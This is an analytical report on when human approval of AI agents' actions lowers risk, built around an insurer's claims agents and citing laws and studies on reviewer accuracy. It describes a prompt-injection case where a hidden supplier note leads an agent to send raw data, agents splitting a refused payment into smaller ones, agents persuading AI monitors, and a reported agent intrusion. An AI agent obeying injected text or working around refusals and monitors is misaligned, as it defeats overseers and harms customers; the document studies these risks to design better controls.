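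These points suggest that agents could approve small claims alone but never refuse one. But if only refusals take up staff time, a short-staffed insurer will tend to pay doubtful claims.

### A break in the chain

A gate can also stop an error cascade, whichever agent made the original mistake. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. A gate gives people that opportunity when it matters most, just before the money leaves.

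However, an approver who sees only the claim record may miss an agent's error and pass it on. She needs evidence that the agents didn't include. She is most useful for questions that no fixed rule can settle, such as whether the photographs show one leak or several.

### The position against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues only against fully autonomous agents, defined as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues accept semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, and think these agents offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

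Their scale has five levels. At the bottom, a program only prints what a model produces. At the fourth level, the model chooses which tools to use, when and how, but developers decide which tools exist. At the top, the model creates and runs new code. The insurer's payment agent is at the fourth level at most, so their proposal wouldn't prohibit the $40,000 payment.

Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks increase as people give up more control, and that a system that can freely execute code could override human control. They also report no clear benefit from full autonomy, which seems too strong because their own analysis finds that agents become more helpful at each level of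 autonomy. Their method can suggest whether a risk rises with autonomy, but not by how much.

The scale also leaves out what an agent can do to people. An agent whose only tool restores electricity is below the top level but could start a fire, while one that writes and runs code on an isolated test machine could do little damage. By the scale alone, that second agent is fully autonomous. By the written definition it isn't, as long as the isolation holds. The definition seems closer to what Mitchell and colleagues fear, and the July 2026 intrusion shows why they worry about agents getting past constraints. (All four worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later attacked.)

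An incident in 1980 illustrates the value of human control. Computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. People could catch the error because they had a second source of information, and the insurer's approver also needs one.

### The case for letting agents act

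Waiting for a person can cause harm. If a pipe bursts at 2 a.m. and the approver starts work at 8, requiring approval for a $600 emergency plumber lets the water run for six hours. The insurer could pay for a night shift or let agents take protective steps alone. An agent might be allowed to switch off the power in a wet kitchen on its own, but not to switch it back on. Cutting the power could still harm someone in the building who depends on a medical device, so the rule would need exceptions.

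Agents may also make fewer mistakes than people on some tasks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that mood, hunger and lack of sleep don't affect agents as they do people. If agents get 0.2% of 10,000 payments wrong and clerks get 1% wrong, banning the agents would raise the number of wrong payments from 20 to 100. Having a person approve the agents' payments would reduce the errors to 10 if she caught half of them. But if she also wrongly blocked 1% of the correct payments, about 100 customers would wait for money the insurer owes them.

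This objection is strong against a ban on agents making routine payments alone, but weaker for rare and severe errors, where nobody has enough data to show that the agents are better. Both sides also have to account for how well people check, because the value of a gate depends on it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that many people wrongly treat human oversight as a cure-all.

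Competition also puts pressure on insurers to skip the gate. If a rival pays claims within an hour and the careful insurer takes two days, customers may leave, and the rival's less careful system will then handle more claims. Thompson would not accept this as an excuse for the head of operations, but it is a reason to prefer a law that binds every insurer. Such a law removes much of the advantage of skipping the gate, although it can't bind companies or governments outside its jurisdiction.

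### Disputes about facts and about who decides

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. The insurer can give agents and clerks the same claims and compare their errors, measure how long approvals take at night, and find out whether customers leave for faster rivals.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the figures. If agents restored power with fewer fires than electricians did, the upstairs neighbour could still object that the head of operations had accepted a risk on his behalf without asking him. Similarly, a customer could claim a right to be heard however accurate the agents were, though having that right wouldn't mean that the person who heard her would judge better.

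A sensible rule is to let the people who bear a risk, or their representatives, decide whether to accept it. The insurer can set its own threshold for overpayments, since it loses the money. But it gains from wrongful refusals, so a regulator or the terms of the policy should limit when it can let an agent refuse claims. The neighbour has no contract with the insurer, so he has to rely on the law for protection.

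### Small actions that add up

If only large actions need human approval, agents can still reach a large result through small steps that no one has to approve. Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations which seem safe separately can combine in harmful ways. Suppose an insurer lets one agent request missing documents, another send reminders, and a third close any file that stays incomplete for 30 days. If the first agent asks a customer for the serial number of an appliance that burned in a fire, she can't provide it, and the third agent closes her file after 30 days. The insurer has then refused her claim without any agent proposing a refusal for a person to approve.

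Small errors can also cause large losses when agents repeat them. If a faulty instruction makes the agents underpay each claim by $30, an insurer that handles 600 claims a day withholds $18,000 a day, or about $6.6 million a year. Few customers will dispute $30, so complaints may never reveal the fault.

The remedy is to limit totals and outcomes as well as single actions. For the closed file, the rule could require approval for any step that ends a claim without payment, treating it as a refusal. For payments, software can add up what each recipient gets over a rolling 30 days. A $20,000 limit on that total would block the fifth $4,500 payment to one repair firm, whereas a daily limit might allow one such payment every day. For the underpayments, the insurer could compare the total its agents pay with the total that customers claim, and investigate if the gap grows.

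Honest repair firms also have busy months, so reaching a limit should lead to a request for human approval, not an automatic refusal. The designer also has to work out which total to count. No single company can see some of these totals. If five insurers use the same model and it misjudges an applicant, she may be unable to get insurance anywhere, although each insurer has turned her down only once.

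### What the law already requires

Existing rules require human involvement in different ways. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

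Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. When the $40,000 went out, the insurer's claims manager could already stop any agent, so she had one of the powers the article describes. But she had 48 seconds for each claim, so it is more doubtful that she could oversee the agents "effectively".

Article 14 does require something close to a gate for remote biometric identification. The deployer can't act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

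These duties don't apply yet. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the 2026 postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The article therefore starts to apply on the same dates as the logging duties, 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It probably won't cover the insurer's household claims either.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more relevant to the insurer and already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused claim could well qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human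 intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An insurer relying on either of these two exceptions could therefore let an agent refuse a claim and involve a human only when the customer asked.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that under the proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Negotiations were still going on in late May, when the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out a revised compromise.

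California has a stricter rule for disciplining and firing employees. The governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use the system's output for the decision if the person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

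To corroborate a system's output, a reviewer must do more than click "approve", but may use the same data as the system. If a broken time clock recorded an employee as absent, the reviewer could check the clock's records and wrongly confirm the absence. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* also points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies". But in an enforcement case, once someone shows that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

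The employer must also give the employee a written notice with a human contact and, on request, a description of the employee's own data. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large company, though courts can order other remedies. Employers and unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions, and some federal aircraft and defence work is exempt. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that a broader version, vetoed by the governor in 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes another Californian measure, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

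The commitment on nuclear weapons has the highest stakes and the least detail. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

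The American account devotes one sentence to the subject and doesn't define human control or provide a way to verify it. That sentence covers the decision to use the weapons but not the systems that inform it. In 1980 the warning itself was wrong, so a president with full control of the decision could still have acted on 2,000 missiles that didn't exist.

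## Whether people can check what agents do

Suppose the insurer's agents take 2,000 actions a day, counting every payment, letter and change to a record, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 67 hours, a day's work for more than eight people. If software sends only the riskiest 2% to the claims manager, she can check those 40 actions in 80 minutes.

How much harm a human reviewer prevents depends on the share of dangerous actions that reach her and the share of those that she catches. Suppose 10 of 2,000 actions are dangerous and the software sends her 8 of them. She stops five or six if she catches 70% of the dangerous actions she sees, but only about one if she catches 14%. At 14%, sending her all 2,000 actions would hardly help, because she would still stop only one or two.

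The first rate depends on how the software ranks risk. If it ranked claims by payment amount, it would send her the $40,000 payment for the kitchen floor but never a $4,000 claim on which the agents had paid only $400.

### How many dangerous actions people catch

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, would by default have an AI model check its actions instead of asking users to approve each one. To compare the two approaches, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.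 The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers did not own any of the code, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. People protecting their own files may check more carefully. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been hastier from the start, which would explain part of the fall.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did much better. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

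This session was short, the requests were in plain language, and more than a third of them were overreach, so the participants had less chance to grow bored. Some of the overreach was mild, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved and many travellers would welcome. The insurer can't assume that either 13.6% or 59.6% applies to its own claims manager.

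Yan had another 35 people write standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received fewer requests than the first group (an average of 10.9 rather than 18) but approved more of the overreach they were asked about (66.8% rather than 40.3%). Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of this group separately, which weakens the comparison, but the result does not support the idea that fewer requests automatically make people more careful.

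### Trust, fatigue and lost practice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, the claims manager approves $40,000 because the agents recommend it. In an error of omission, she overlooks a doubtful claim because the software didn't flag it. Errors of omission are a particular danger when software selects the riskiest 2%, because staff may assume it has cleared the rest.

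Experts can also be misled by wrong AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts judge whether a measurement on a tissue sample was above or below a threshold, then showed them an AI system's advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to correct a mistake 29 times and to abandon a correct judgement 38 times (about 7% of assessments). The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher than 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

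The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If the claims manager can approve with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse, the insurer is encouraging her to approve.

Approval fatigue occurs when people have answered dozens of similar requests and stop reading them, whether or not they trust the agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove inattention. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

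Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do to the files; some reports had both problems. One request showed the command to run a script but not the script's contents. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because nobody counted the sessions that went well.

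Loss of skill is harder to document, and the evidence for it is thin. A claims manager who only confirms the agents' readings gets less practice at reading invoices, and staff who join later may never learn. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent AI help made people feel they understood a great deal while they learned the least, but that research concerns learning something new, not losing a skill over years. As an inexpensive precaution, reviewers could process a few claims each week from the original documents, without seeing the agents' figures. The insurer could use the same claims to measure the agents' errors.

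### One action, several agents

Even an attentive reviewer may be unable to judge an action if the reasons for it are spread over earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

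Checking is harder when several agents are involved. The insurer's payment request could read "$40,000, within the policy limit, documents complete". Three agents contributed to that line, and the reviewer would have to check the work of all three to find the mistake.

Hossain and colleagues tested four designs on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

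| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

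The last design put the user's restriction at the top and explained in two sentences that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from showing people the information, and the further gain from organising it could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a link through several steps, organising the information didn't help, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the organised version. Reviewers would probably be less alert in real work, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe.

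A clearer display can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the cart contained only two. For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The claims manager could make the same mistake if she read the agents' reasoning without opening the invoice.

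### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with about 9% for experienced users.

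Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. It argues that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The other experiments support that argument where there are 2,000 actions a day. But the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

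Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to correct, as Anthropic acknowledges, because people can test and review it before release. The insurer could supervise draft letters by interrupting the agent, but it can't interrupt a payment that takes a second, so it needs to require approval before the money leaves.

The same study examined nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's developer service. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 16 of the insurer's 2,000 daily actions would be irreversible, and the manager could check them in about half an hour. The insurer probably has more, because it pays and refuses claims all day. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, so the work that was hardest to follow got the least supervision. A Claude model made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement,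 so the true rates of involvement may be lower.

### What a good gate shows

For the $40,000 payment, the claims manager's screen should show the exact amount and account number, taken from the software that will make the transfer rather than from an agent's description. Her approval should cover only that transfer. If an agent changes the amount afterwards, the software should require her approval again.

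She needs to see the payment alongside its source evidence, here the invoice and the sum on the customer's claim form. She could then spot the $4,000 within seconds. A fixed rule should put the whole invoice on the screen every time, because an agent that chooses its own evidence will probably choose what agrees with its conclusion. Such evidence can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI help raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but their rate of resisting wrong advice fell from 92% to 35% when the advice came with a supporting citation.

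The software could also ask the manager to type the total she reads on the invoice before it shows her the agents' figure. According to *Trusting the Tool*, having people decide before they see an AI system's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Typing the total would add a few seconds to each of her 40 reviews.

She also needs to know what happens if she refuses. She may approve a doubtful payment if she thinks refusing it will cancel the customer's claim, but refusing is easy if the customer only has to wait another day. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the action can be undone. It adds that agents are designed to look for another way to complete the task after a refusal. A payment agent refused $40,000 might try eight payments of $5,000, so the refusal has to apply to the whole claim, not just one request.

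Reviewers have enough time when the insurer bases their number on measured review times and never treats an unanswered request as approved. To have real power, the manager must be able to stop the agents and recall a recent transfer herself. The practitioners interviewed in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* add that she must be able to investigate and refuse without the workflow making it difficult.

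Two other methods reduce the number of requests. One is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, which cut Claude Code's requests by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This works for drafting and calculation but not for a payment, which has to leave the sandbox. The other, described in Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, is to have the user approve a whole plan before work starts. Users seem to read plans, since they reject 39% of them. But the insurer's plan would have been "read the invoice, check the policy, pay the claim", which looks right even if the agent later misreads the invoice.

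### Testing a gate with known errors

The insurer can measure how often the manager catches errors by planting some of its own, as Anthropic's vendor did. Suppose it adds two false payment requests to the 40 she reviews each day and cancels any that she approves. After 40 working days, she will have reviewed 80 false requests. If she caught 56, her catch rate is 70%, give or take about 10 percentage points.

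The planted errors should resemble real ones, including wrong account numbers and mistakes she can find only by comparing several agents' work. Some should come at the end of the day, when she is most tired. It is fair to tell her that tests happen without telling her when. Two errors in 42 requests may still be more than she would see in ordinary work, so the test could overstate how alert she normally is.

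ITPro's practitioners rely on the override rate, the share of requests that a reviewer refuses. One suspects that people are approving requests without checking them if they approve 99% of what an agent proposes, and another considers an override rate near zero a warning sign. Such rates are a good reason to investigate, but they can also occur when reviewers are careful. If only 0.2% of requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8%.

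Suppose instead that 2% of requests are wrong, and the manager catches 70% of these and mistakenly refuses 1% of the correct ones. She refuses about 2.4% of all requests. A manager who refused 2.4% of requests at random would have the same override rate but catch only about 2.4% of the wrong ones. Planting errors and measuring how many each manager catches would show the difference.

The insurer can also measure how long the manager spends on each claim. If a careful colleague needs 90 seconds to compare a claim with its documents and the manager's median is 10 seconds, she can't be reading the documents. The insurer should count the correct payments she refuses too, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every planted error.

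### When to pause the agents

The threshold for the catch rate should depend on how much harm the insurer will accept. In the first example, 10 actions a day were dangerous and 8 reached the manager. If the insurer will accept at most 6 dangerous actions a day getting through, she has to stop at least 4 of the 8, a catch rate of 50%. This threshold and the others below are illustrative.

| Warning sign | Threshold | What to pause |
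|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | She catches fewer than 20 of the last 40 planted errors | Actions that depend on this gate |
| Severe error | She approves one planted error that could have injured someone | That type of action |
| Hurried review | Her median time is under half of a careful colleague's | New requests, until she has help |
| Backlog | Requests outnumber what reviewers can clear that day | New requests |
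| Failed refusal | One refused action goes ahead anyway | Every agent that can take that action |

A sample of 40 is large enough for the first rule because a reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% would catch fewer than 20 of the 40 by chance less than 1% of the time. The severe-error rule is much stricter because waiting for 40 results is too dangerous when a mistake could kill someone.

A pause delays honest customers' payments, so the insurer needs staff who can process urgent claims by hand. If it has none, managers will be reluctant to pause anything.

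### AI reviewers as a supplement

Anthropic's automated AI check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands that the company's testers saw (89%), and did equally well late in a session. It did worse in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It missed 17% of them, mostly because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which for the insurer would be about eight a day.

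*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a less favourable outside test, in which the check missed as many as 81% of dangerous actions and 36.8% of actions never reached it. The result evidently depends heavily on which cases the tester chooses, so the insurer would have to plant errors to test an AI reviewer too.

Having a person review the commands that an AI check allows may help little. Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were worse at catching what the AI missed than at catching dangerous commands in general. People and models can make the same mistakes, much as different AI checkers do. A person's review helps more if she has evidence that the model lacks, such as information from a phone call with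 the customer.

Letting a person overrule the AI can weaken protection. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that overreached. The participants approved the overreaching actions 46.1% of the time. Blocking all 10 would have prevented the overreach, but it would also have stopped 3 actions that the user needed. When Claude Code's automatic mode blocks an action, it generally keeps it blocked and has the agent look for a safer route. If the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user.

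Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what the AI reviewer reads, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve its actions. It also runs this check when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as though the user had written it, which makes it harder to tell later whether the user wanted the task done. Another check, run when the results come back, can only add a warning.

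An automatic reviewer also needs a complete record. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. With one agent, blocking whatever the monitor flagged or couldn't assess cut test runs with an unauthorised action from 52 in 120 to 6, while completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100. With a complete record, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but it caught only 51 when part of the record was missing.

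Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This recommendation fits its 13.6% figure only if those people review more carefully than Anthropic's testers did.

### When approval lowers risk and when it only moves blame

Human approval lowers risk if most dangerous actions reach a reviewer who has time to examine them, can see evidence the agents didn't select, and can stop an action by refusing it. The insurer could meet these conditions for 40 large payments a day, with the invoice on the screen. The $40,000 payment would have been one of the easier errors to catch. The insurer could plant errors to test whether the manager catches such mistakes, and it shouldn't rely on the approval step until it has the results.

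Approval mostly shifts blame to the manager if she has to approve 600 payments a day from the claim record alone. Her name would appear in the log beside the $40,000 payment, although she had 48 seconds to review it and no invoice, and she would become the moral crumple zone. Requiring approval can also increase the risk. If the head of operations removes the $5,000 cap because "a person approves everything now", the insurer replaces a limit that blocked every larger payment with a reviewer who may stop one wrong payment in seven.

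A weak approval step can still be worth having if it takes little time or money and nobody relaxes the other controls because of it. But if the head of operations keeps the agents running at the same pace after tests show that the manager catches 14% of errors, he should answer for most of the errors she misses.
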